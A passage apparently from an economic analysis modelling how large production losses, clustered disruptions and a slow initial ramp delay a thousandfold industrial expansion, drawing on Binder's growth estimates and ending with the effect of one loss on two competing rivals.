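| Low | 84% | 12.0 | 11.8 to 13.2 |
| Middle | 69% | 12.6 | 12.1 to 14.0 |
| High | 27% | 14.9 | 13.0 to 18.0 |

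The median delay is under three months in the low case, ten months in the middle case and a little over three years in the high case. In the low and middle cases, most expansions have no large loss, so the median time is shorter than ten long-run doubling times (12.2 years in the low case and 12.9 in the middle case).

Outcomes in the middle case fall into fairly distinct groups by number of large losses. Without one, the expansion takes 12.4 years, give or take about three months for ordinary stoppages. One loss raises this to 13.7 years and two raise it to 15, but the chance of two or more is about 6%. In the high case, a typical expansion has one or two large losses and four or more are possible, so the range is wide. Stocks and spares would shorten the average time from 15.3 to 13.7 years (own calculations).

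Losses that come in clusters, as they did in the world wars, would widen the range further, because more expansions would suffer no losses and a few would suffer several in quick succession.

Starting from today's economy causes a similar delay, even without disasters. If all of industry took four years to double the first time and two years the second, as Binder estimates for electricity generation, and then grew at the baseline rate, a thousandfold expansion would take 15.4 years (own calculation). The slow start adds 3.7 years, slightly more than the median delay from disruptions in the high case.

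Smaller growth targets take less time to reach, so a disruption is less likely along the way. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. On the same timetable, output would grow tenfold in about seven and a half years, and at the middle rate there is roughly an 80% chance that no 30% loss would occur in that time. One such loss would delay tenfold output by a little over a year (own calculations).

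A delay of that length is much more serious for a country or company competing with a rival. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If two rivals of equal size grow at the baseline rate and only one suffers a 30% loss with slow repair, that one ends up half the size of the other (own calculation). It stays half the size as long as both grow at the same rate, even though the loss adds little to the time the world's industry takes to reach a given size.
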